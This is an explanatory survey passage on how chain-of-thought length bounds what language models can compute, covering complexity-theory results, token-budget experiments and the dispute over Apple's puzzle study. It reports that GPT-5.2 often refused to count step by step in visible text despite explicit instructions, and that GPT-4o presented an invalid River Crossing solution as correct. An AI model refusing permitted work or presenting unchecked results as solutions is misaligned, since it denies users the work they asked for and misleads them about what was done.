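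These results leave open whether a slightly longer chain always makes more problems solvable. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that it does. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens, raising the budget to r(n)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, however small ε > 0 is. For example, some problems can be solved with a budget of n^1.01 tokens but not with a budget of n.

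Le and colleagues begin their proof with the time hierarchy theorem from the 1960s, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating from transformers to ordinary computers and back is too imprecise to detect small increases, so this step alone proves only that t⁹ tokens are better than t. To get a finer result, they pad inputs with blank symbols. If n^1.01 tokens were no better than n, padding would show that the next small increase was useless too, and so on. Together, these steps would make a large increase useless, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem. The result needs no unproven conjecture, but the problems it produces are artificial.

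### How short can a chain for the cups be?

The most relevant lower bound for the cups comes from Amiri and colleagues, who studied an idealised transformer in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. In this setting, regular languages in AC0 need no chain, and all others need a chain whose length is at least proportional to the input length. The cup problem is outside AC0, so a chain that records only √n of the n orders, for example, cannot work. This result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

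The proof fixes some of the input symbols so that they draw every attention head away from the rest. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, fixing a fraction of the symbols determines every token of the chain and the answer, while many symbols are still free to change. The model then can't reliably tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, because changing any free bit changes the correct answer. The same is true of the cups, where changing one move always changes the final order. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to it. Amiri and colleagues chose the idealisation partly because studies of trained models often find heads that concentrate on very few positions.

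### Limited information across a cut

Some tasks need a chain even though one pass has enough depth for them. A single majority gate can decide whether a list of bits has more ones than zeros, yet large models do badly on long lists without a chain. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to a limit on how much information can move from one part of the input to another while the model produces a token. They formalize this idea as the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

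Cut the input anywhere into a front part and a back part. The back part has to produce the answer, and it can learn about the front in only two ways:

- a summary of a bits, which the front computes without seeing the back, just as earlier positions in a language model cannot look ahead;
- up to b tokens copied from the front, together with their positions, which a scoring rule selects and which may depend on the back.

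A BAPO solves a problem if it gives the right answer for every cut, and the problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of every length. The two parts can otherwise compute any function, even one that no program can compute.

This measure ranks tasks very differently than depth does. The cups task is easy for a BAPO because the front of the input only has to pass on the order so far, and seven bits are enough to encode the 120 possible orders. The BAPO lower bounds therefore don't apply to this task.

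| Task | Depth: within TC0? | Information across a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | Yes | 1 bit |
| Final order of five cups | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ | 7 bits |
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | Yes | Grows with the input |
| Triplet matching: do two numbers in a list add up to 0 with the last one, modulo m? | Yes, by trying all pairs at once | Grows with the input |
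| Graph reachability: do the listed one-way links connect s to t? | Probably not | Grows with the input |

A chain of thought helps with the last three tasks because every new token comes from a fresh BAPO step, with its own summary and copied tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that if a and b stay fixed, each of these tasks needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the input size (for graphs, the number of links). They did this by constructing two inputs that have opposite answers but look identical at every step.

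For majority with a one-bit summary, the construction needs three front parts. Apart from filler, the first contains three 1s, the second two 1s and a 0, and the third one 1 and two 0s. One back part contains one 1 and two 0s. It gives a majority with the first front part, four 1s against two 0s, but a tie with the second and a minority with the third. Another back part, with two 1s and a 0, gives a majority with the second front part but a tie with the third. One bit allows only two summaries, so by the pigeonhole principle two of the three front parts must share one. With a bits, the same argument uses 2ᵃ + 1 front parts.

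The filler is the same in both inputs. It contains as many zeros as ones, so it doesn't affect the majority, and it occupies the positions that the scoring rule ranks highest, so the back part copies only filler. Each new token of the chain can change the scores and so may require more filler, but only a fixed amount per step. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, a long enough input has room for all the filler. The back part then receives the same summary and the same copied tokens for both inputs at every step, so it writes the same chain and the same answer, which is wrong for one of the two inputs.

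A chain of linear length is also enough for triplet matching. For each entry, the model writes the number that entry would need as a partner and checks whether that number is on the list. The best known constructions take about n log n tokens for majority, if the model writes its count in binary, and about n² for reachability on a graph with n nodes. Some tasks that are hard for a BAPO need fewer tokens. For example, √n tokens are enough to follow √n pointers through a list of n entries, because the model only has to write the entries it visits.

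The lower bounds are theorems about BAPOs with fixed bandwidth. Whether they apply to a real model depends on how much information that model can move reliably. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers only on majority, and these solved it for 256 bits in one pass, so not every transformer needs a linear chain for inputs of that length. A count up to 256 fits into about eight bits, which a network with specialised training can evidently pass on. Evidence that general-purpose models have a much tighter limit has to come from experiments.

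### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a budget

Tomlinson and colleagues tested two commercial models on the three hard tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples at each size, half of which had the answer yes. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. They also gave GPT-5.2 two tasks that are easy for a BAPO, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings were equal. It did both almost perfectly without reasoning, and with reasoning its token use levelled off as the inputs grew.

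Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing at its smallest budget, 128 tokens, and improved greatly when the model could choose its own budget. It then used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75 per cent on the longer lists. Counting 101 bits takes far fewer than 8,000 tokens, so the drop was due to a learned-behaviour limit, not a shortage of tokens.

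To test smaller budgets, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words of visible text. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the results got worse as the inputs grew. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect even at size 101. That is about two words per item, which fits a linear requirement with a small constant. Much of the longer internal reasoning was therefore unnecessary. If the bound applies, however, a 200-word cap would fail on larger inputs, as would any method of shortening chains that sets one limit for all input sizes.

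On majority, by contrast, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step in its visible answer, or jumped straight to a wrong total, even when the prompt told it to count one bit at a time. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained or instructed the model not to reveal its internal reasoning. The model counted almost perfectly when it reasoned internally, so a tester who saw only its scores without internal reasoning could easily and wrongly conclude that a chain of thought doesn't help with majority.

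Practical chains can be much longer than the theoretical minimum. He and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models on an equivalent form of the A5 task, in which the model follows one object through 4 to 16 rotations and names its final orientation. The models needed about 512 tokens before a chain helped, although listing the orientation after each rotation would have taken only 4 to 16 names. Beyond eight rotations, no model scored above 7.5 per cent, even with its full chain.

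### One long chain or many short ones

Inference compute is all the computation used to produce an answer, and the same amount can allow very different numbers of sequential passes. Ten thousand tokens in one chain allow up to ten thousand passes that build on each other. A hundred separate attempts of 100 tokens use the same number of tokens, but no result in them can build on more than 100 passes. Running attempts in parallel widens the computation, as filler tokens do. If every attempt is a single pass and the system takes a majority vote, the system is still a shallow circuit, because voting adds only one layer of gates. On long lists from A5, the hardest version of the cups, a majority vote over a million such attempts would still be right about one time in 60.

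The result changes if a tester counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. Sixty independent guesses among 60 possible orders include the right one nearly two-thirds of the time. But someone still has to identify the right guess, which in this task requires tracking the cups.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Let Me Think!* that, for certain hard distributions of graphs, deciding which nodes are connected takes either one long chain of thought or exponentially many short ones. They found the long chain's advantage both in small models trained on the task and in large reasoning models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compares a chain of thought with voting over many short answers, using the same number of tokens for each, on tasks made up of many simple steps. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, voting improved the results only marginally,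 and they remained far worse than with a chain of thought.

On ordinary maths problems, parallel attempts can be the better choice. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave three small reasoning models a total of 16,000 tokens per problem. Splitting the tokens among several independent chains gave about 22 per cent more accuracy than extending one chain by telling the model to wait and think more, and about 47 per cent more than forcing one chain to a set length. Extending a chain could also make results worse. This is consistent with the theory, since a longer chain only makes more serial steps possible, and a model that has already finished may fill the extra space with repetition or change a right answer to a wrong one. Independent chains that are each long enough for the problem give the model several chances to avoid a mistake.

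### Success as a function of the budget

Since a score depends on the number of tokens, testers can report scores at a range of token budgets instead of a single score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2026 for frontier models working as agents, which can run commands and use the results. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. On maths and academic questions, the gain up to 5 million tokens was about 22 per cent. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks required budgets above 10 million tokens, and a few took up to 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

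The token budget also changes estimates of progress. For the cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated models' time horizons at 80 per cent success instead of 50. The best current models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

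A token cap limits performance most on long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to succeed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, with wide variation. An hour of human work corresponded to millions of tokens, and a week's work to billions. The institute also found that success on cybersecurity tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and gaining the last few points on a hard benchmark takes a very large number of additional tokens.

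These curves don't separate depth from the other benefits of a larger budget. An agent can use tokens to reason, carry out steps, check its work or start again after a mistake. The gains were largest where agents can test their work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model plateaued within the usual budget.

Testers can also learn from scores that stay flat as the token budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulates a wide range of token limits for two anonymous models, with runs of up to 5 million tokens. For one of them, a much larger budget brought only a negligible improvement on Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity exercises. A tight budget therefore does not explain that model's failures, at least up to the largest budget tested.

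### Are the written steps decorative?

A common objection is that the text of a chain has little to do with how the model finds its answer. The Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science on this question as far from settled. Several findings support the objection. Meaningless filler tokens can reproduce some of the gains from a chain, and chains often omit the real reasons for an answer. Li and colleagues point to studies in which models improved even when the worked examples in their prompts contained incorrect steps.

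Many steps also seem unnecessary. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) has a reasoning model solve each problem several times and keeps the shortest solution. This works at least as well as a majority vote over all the solutions and uses less compute. If every token in the longer chains had been necessary, the shortest solutions should have been worse. GPT-5.2's success with 200 words also suggests that many steps can be left out.

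The content of the chain may still matter. He and colleagues tested this more directly by letting a model finish its chain, replacing the chain with something else, and making the model answer at once. If the replacement doesn't depend on what the chain contained, the model has only a constant number of passes left, so the task's accuracy ceiling applies, which for A5 is 1 in 60, or 0.0167. Small transformers that were always right with their chains scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188 without them. Models further trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for the final answer, fell from between 0.709 and 0.804 to the same level.

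They then repeated the test on four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and from two years of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition.

| What happened to the chain | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler replaced it, MATH-500 | All four models lost 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Filler replaced it, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-32B lost 0.82 and 0.69 |
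| Its sentences were in random order | Changed by at most 0.045 |
| Its tokens were in random order | As bad as an empty chain: 0 on AIME, 0.333 on MATH-500 for Qwen3-32B |

Shuffling the sentences only affects how the model reads a chain it has already finished, so the fact that it does no harm doesn't support the objection. By then one of the sentences usually states the answer, and the model can find it in any order. Cutting chains short gave a similar result. When Qwen3-32B kept the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its chain on AIME 2024, its accuracy was 13, 33 and 60 per cent respectively, and the part it kept already contained the right answer in 16, 38 and 68 per cent of cases. So the last pass mostly copies out a result that the model found earlier, while writing the chain.

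The effect of shuffling the tokens is harder to interpret. The right answer still appeared in 33 to 45 per cent of the scrambled chains, but the models couldn't use it. He and colleagues argue that putting the tokens back in order takes more serial work than one forward pass can do. A simpler explanation is that the scrambled text no longer indicates which number is the answer.

For the maths benchmarks, the ceiling on one-pass accuracy is also unknown. The losses show that these four models depended on their chains, but a different model might solve more of the problems in one pass. On MATH-500, the accuracy that remained after erasure ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 and was highest for the largest model. The tests also don't show which steps mattered. A model could write 10,000 tokens, need only 500 of them, and still fail when all 10,000 are erased.

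### Where the serial-depth account predicts badly

If chains of thought help because they add serial depth, they should help most on problems with many dependent steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, registered predictions of this kind before most of the results were available. The study compared direct answers with chains of up to 2,048 tokens for two Qwen models and one Llama model.

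| Benchmark | Predicted effect of a chain | Measured effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH (maths problems) | Large gain | +54 to +68 |
| MMLU and ARC-Challenge (mostly factual questions) | None, or a loss | 0 to +4.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Moderate gain | −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2, depending on the model |

The maths results fit the prediction well. Within MATH, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a chain fell from 45.5 per cent on problems with one equation to 15.4 per cent on those with seven or more. With a chain it stayed between 82 and 89 per cent. On MMLU, chains did slightly better than direct answers with all three models, although Kurtulush had predicted that direct answers would do at least as well, on the theory that extra tokens only add noise to shallow tasks. On HumanEval, a chain reduced the smaller Qwen model's accuracy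 by more than a third. Kurtulush does not explain this drop. Direct answers on HumanEval could run to 256 tokens, so the comparison was between writing a program at once and explaining it first.

Even the successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. A chain of thought adds total computation as well as depth, and the study couldn't separate the two. The theorem behind the predictions also applies only to prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. A school maths problem with two to eight steps isn't serial in the theorists' sense either, because they use the term only for tasks whose number of steps grows without limit.

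The account also doesn't explain why chains help on tasks that one pass can solve in principle. Majority, multiplication and deciding whether a count is odd or even all lie within TC0, yet chains help with each. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive the answer is to the input. When changing any one bit changes the answer, a transformer can represent the function in one pass only with finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds on long inputs. A chain divides the task into steps that each depend on a few tokens and are much easier to learn. A large gain from a chain therefore does not prove that the task was too deep for a single pass.

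## Did reasoning models fail long puzzles because they ran out of tokens?

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became the best-known claim that reasoning models have a ceiling. The team gave several models four puzzles in increasing sizes and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Critics answered that the models had run out of tokens, and the team replied in a revised version in November 2025. The dispute is a good test of the token-budget explanation because anyone can calculate how many tokens a full answer to one of the puzzles takes.

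### Four puzzles in growing sizes

The team chose puzzles whose size can change while the rules stay the same, and wrote simulators that check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides in a row with one free space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
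| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

Most of the tests compared pairs of models that share a base but differ in whether they write a long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The team also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and of a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and no model could run code. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but a Tower of Hanoi solution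 did not have to be the shortest one.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. At medium sizes, the reasoning models did better. Above a certain size, both kinds scored zero, even when given equal numbers of tokens. (Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 per cent.) Accuracy could fall steeply. As the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks in under 80 per cent of attempts and almost never solved it with 8.

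The reasoning models' chains of thought grew with the puzzle at first, but became shorter as the puzzle approached the size at which the models failed, even though most of the token budget was unused. This effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The team also searched Claude's chains for complete solutions. On small puzzles, the right solution often came early and wrong ones followed. On medium puzzles it came late, and on the largest it did not appear.

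Even when the team put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks. The paper concludes that the results suggest "an inherent compute scaling limit" in reasoning models. That claim covers far more than the handful of models tested.

### How many tokens does a solution take?

The most widely shared reply was Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote it partly with Anthropic's Claude Opus and listed the model as first author. The first version assumed that a model has to write out the full sequence of moves again at every step, at about 5 tokens per move. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves:

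> tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)²

The comment used this to derive a limit of 7 or 8 disks for a budget of 64,000 tokens, which matched the reported collapse almost exactly. But the formula gives 5 × 127² ≈ 80,600 tokens for 7 disks, so it implies a limit of 6. Claude often solved 7 disks within the budget, which would have been impossible if the formula were right. The assumption was also wrong about the task, because the Apple prompt asked for one list of moves at the end, not a new list after every move.

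The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen meant the comment as a joke and was surprised when people took it seriously. Marcus used the comment's errors to argue that the Apple result stood, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen's corrected version no longer squares the number of moves and allows about 10 tokens per move, which greatly changes the estimated limit.

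| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit into 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

The budget therefore makes 13 disks impossible. It may also rule out 12, because the prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer needs about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 41,000 for 11. The Apple team's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

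The token limit doesn't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the answer takes up 4 per cent of the budget. The corrected comment concedes that most of the models collapsed before 9 disks. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus likewise argued that the limit is a real flaw in the largest tests, but that the 255 moves needed for 8 disks fit well within it.

The token-budget explanation has been repeated in cases where the arithmetic doesn't support it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated 8 tokens per move, found that a 64,000-token budget runs out at about 13 disks, and wrote that this corresponds to the failure points in the Apple paper. But the models in that paper failed at about 8 disks, and because each disk doubles the number of moves, 13 disks take about 32 times as many moves as 8. They add that the chain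 of thought took 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately complex puzzles. Even after subtracting 20,000 tokens, the budget has room for the 8-disk solution at least seventeen times. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who wrote that he had only skimmed the Apple paper, also summarised it as making puzzles harder until the models run out of output tokens.

### What goes wrong at eight disks

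A model can stop writing long before it reaches its token limit. Opus and Lawsen quote a Tower of Hanoi response, posted by a Twitter user, that breaks off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early probably explains some failures on large puzzles, and it fits the shrinking reasoning chains. A larger token budget would not change this habit, so it is a different explanation from running out of tokens. It is a learned-behaviour limit, as it was for the models in LIFEBench that stopped short of the requested text length.

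The Apple team also found wrong moves, whereas a model that followed the right pattern and then stopped early would produce only correct ones. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. Claude's chains of thought shrank less than o3-mini's, but its accuracy collapsed too.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explained the failures, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. Each answer was short, so the model wouldn't hit a token cap or have a reason to stop early. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks. In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They kept using many tokens even on the larger puzzles,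 but struggled from as few as 4 disks, often because they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. The exact thresholds are rough because each size had only ten runs, but the extra tokens clearly didn't lead to success in this version.

Random choice of tokens is not the main cause either. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so a long list of moves gives many chances for an unlucky pick. When the Apple team turned off random choice for DeepSeek-R1, the model failed completely at 8 disks. With random choice, it had solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts at 8 disks and failed completely only at 9.

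The remaining explanation is that the models make mistakes in carrying out a method they can describe. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) largely isolated such mistakes by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for only the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle. The disks had random labels, so the models could not recite a memorised solution, and the prompt gave a rule for finding which disk to move at each step. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100 and finds the last 1, which is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors that build up in the attention mechanism rather than to a failure of reasoning.

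Their rule also shows why the forward-pass limit is a poor explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution, the move number determines which disk moves and, together with the total number of disks, where it goes. A model therefore only has to count the moves it has made, and counting is within TC0. It doesn't have to work through those moves one after another, as it does with the five cups.

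The errors do not depend only on how many moves a model has written. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with 10. The shortest way to move 12 disks from the first peg to the third starts by moving the top 10 to the third peg, as a step toward moving the top 11 to the middle peg. The first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are therefore exactly the 10-disk solution. Claude made mistakes in the 12-disk puzzle on moves that it got right in the 10-disk puzzle, apparently because it had been told to solve a larger puzzle. Neither the token budget nor the difficulty of the individual moves can explain this.

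This also makes the experiment with the supplied algorithm less surprising, because if the models already knew the method, giving it to them again would change little. To answer this objection, the Apple team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, arguing that its solution is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. However, the pseudocode for Checker Jumping was a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Carrying it out by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains. The result shows that the models did not benefit from this search procedure, but it does not show that they would fail to follow a procedure that gives each move directly.

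Models may also fail in different ways on the two puzzles. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini the strategy and asked for each move separately. Its errors were rare and evenly spread in the Tower of Hanoi but concentrated on a few hard steps in Checker Jumping.

### River Crossing and the puzzles without a solution

The comment by Opus and Lawsen was right about a serious error in River Crossing. The Apple team had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three people, which is impossible to solve, and scored every attempt as a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that a boat for two is enough for at most three pairs, a boat for three is enough for at most five, and a boat for four or more is enough for any number.

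The revised paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs, on the grounds that they need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. The Apple team maintains that its main finding still holds, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, which take very few tokens to list, and Claude typically made its first mistake by the fourth move. In one of the reasoning chains printed in the paper, Claude treated a legal position with two pairs as a violation of the rules.

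Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that most of Apple's models failed. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. Its success rate was lowest and its token use highest with five pairs and a three-person boat.

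The 100-pair puzzle is easy to plan because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two complete pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no position can break the rule. The routine takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings and no search. With five pairs and a boat for three, pairs have to separate and only a few sequences work. A River Crossing puzzle with more pairs is therefore not always harder. But 197 correct moves in a row are still evidence that the model can carry out a long solution. The same model failed to complete the 255 moves of an 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, even in short stages, so the length of the solution alone does not determine where it fails.

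Opus and Lawsen also suggested that the Apple team had penalised models for correctly identifying puzzles as impossible. That may have happened in some cases, but a model's output calling a puzzle impossible is weak evidence that the model correctly identified it as such. When Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini solvable puzzles without tools, its output in some runs confidently described them as logically impossible.

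### Writing a program instead of a list

Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the solution itself. The full solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 328,000 tokens. The program took fewer than 5,000, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right. There were too few trials for precise figures, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a standard beginner's exercise and is widely available online.

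Lawsen's program test shows that the models could produce a correct general method in some form, so ignorance of the method was not the reason they failed at 8 disks. It does not show that they could carry the method out, because a computer runs the program. Apple's experiment with the supplied algorithm also suggests that ignorance of the method was not the cause, although Apple and Lawsen drew opposite conclusions from their results.

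Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini and GPT-4o, an older model that is not a reasoning model, a Python interpreter to run the programs they wrote. Both models solved River Crossing with up to five pairs and a boat that holds three, usually by a systematic search. Such a search would take too long for 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. For that puzzle, GPT-4o wrote a faulty shortcut, ran it and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty, but it discovered the mistake by simulating the plan and then found the routine with complete pairs.

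Khan and colleagues treat this as a striking reversal, from calling the puzzle impossible to solving a much larger version. But the larger version, 20 pairs with a boat for four, is easier in one respect, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's success without tools on 100 pairs shows. The comparison at five pairs is fairer because the puzzle is the same with and without Python. On that puzzle, o4-mini failed without the interpreter and succeeded with it. The effect is large, but it comes from a few recorded conversations with a single model.

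Whether success with a program answers the Apple paper depends on whether the claimed ceiling applies to models with tools. The Apple team excluded tools on purpose and compared the puzzles to a maths exam where students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to test understanding. Marcus uses the same comparison. He also counts the programs as a victory for his long-held view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without its tools when even ChatGPT comes with a code interpreter. These positions are compatible, because the model failed at 8 disks on its own in 2025 but could have succeeded with an interpreter. People who want to know what AI systems can do for them should care about the result with tools, and they can use the result without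 tools to judge how far to trust a long calculation that nobody has run through a program.

Marcus's other replies concern what the failures imply. He answers the objection that many people also fail at 8 disks by saying that we build computers precisely to do long calculations without errors. He answers the objection that larger models might succeed by saying that nobody can tell in advance which model is large enough for which puzzle, so a success at 6 disks can give a false sense of mastery. This second answer is his strongest, and the steep fall between 7 and 8 disks supports it. But it shows a problem with reliability, not a limit on language models in general. If one model fails at 8 disks and a later one at 10, users should still test every new puzzle size, but the limit has moved. Chan cautions in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that one such paper should not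 change anyone's view of fundamental limits very much, because earlier work had already reported many limits and also argued that they matter less in practice.

### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. Four of the models were newer systems: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. The others were a Qwen model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the original study. Each puzzle had at least five levels of difficulty.

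| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All models solved levels 1 and 2, and the weaker ones failed at level 3. At level 4 only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had not collapsed. |
| Checker Jumping | Several models collapsed at level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, but all had collapsed by levels 5 to 6. |
| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable, while the others often collapsed between levels 2 and 6. |

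The best newer models thus solved harder puzzles before failing, but none was best at every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro got furthest in Checker Jumping and was one of the two best at River Crossing, but it collapsed in the Tower of Hanoi at a level where DeepSeek V3.2 did not. DeepSeek V3.2 was among the models that often failed at River Crossing. If all the models shared one ceiling on reasoning, they should fail in a similar order on each puzzle. The mixed results fit differences in training better.

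These results don't show how much the token budget contributed to failures at the higher levels. Utsho and colleagues set the budget high enough for the easier levels and deliberately did not raise it for the harder ones. They also recorded a "collapse" whenever a model failed to produce a complete, readable solution within the budget, whether it ran out of tokens, gave up early or got the format wrong. Separating these causes would only require the number of tokens each failed attempt used and a second run with a larger cap.

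Utsho and colleagues interpret the abrupt drops in accuracy as a sign that the models match patterns, because they expect accuracy to decline gradually when a model follows an algorithm. But their own formula for compounding errors also predicts a sharp drop, so the shape of the curve does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Which limit did each puzzle reach?

| Result without tools | Did the budget rule out an answer? | Kind of limit |
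|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 11 disks | No, one list takes 4 to 32% of it | Learned behaviour |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | Only if the model writes the list twice | Learned behaviour, possibly also token budget |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks or more | Yes | Token budget |
| Checker Jumping, 4 checkers a side | No, the solution has 24 moves | Learned behaviour |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for two | No, the solution has 11 moves | Learned behaviour |
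| River Crossing, 6 pairs or more, boat for three | No answer exists | None, because the puzzle is impossible |
| Blocks World, large stacks | No, by Lawsen's estimate of about two moves per block | Probably learned behaviour |

The River Crossing entries are the most certain. A second language model solved the three-pair puzzle without tools, so that failure cannot be a limit of language models in general, and nobody can solve the impossible version. The Apple team suggests that the models may have seen few examples of River Crossing in training, which would also make the three-pair failure a limit of learned behaviour. Blocks World is the least certain entry, because the critics and replications focused on the other puzzles.

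For the Tower of Hanoi at 8 disks, several findings together suggest that the models didn't fail because they ran out of tokens. The answer fits into the budget many times over, the first mistakes come early, asking for shorter answers doesn't prevent them, and the models can write a correct program for the task. Showing that chain of thought in general is limited would require a reason why no training could make a model carry out 255 simple moves, and the Apple paper gives none. At 13 disks the token limit is real, but it is due to the puzzle as much as the model. The number of moves roughly doubles with every disk, so any fixed budget is too small for a large enough puzzle, whatever system writes the answer.

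## Must small errors add up until long reasoning fails?

The models that failed at 8 disks had tokens to spare, and some of them made a wrong move partway through a solution they had begun correctly. A well-known argument holds that such failures are unavoidable. If each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result, a chain of T steps is right with probability

> P(all steps right) = p × p × … × p = p^T

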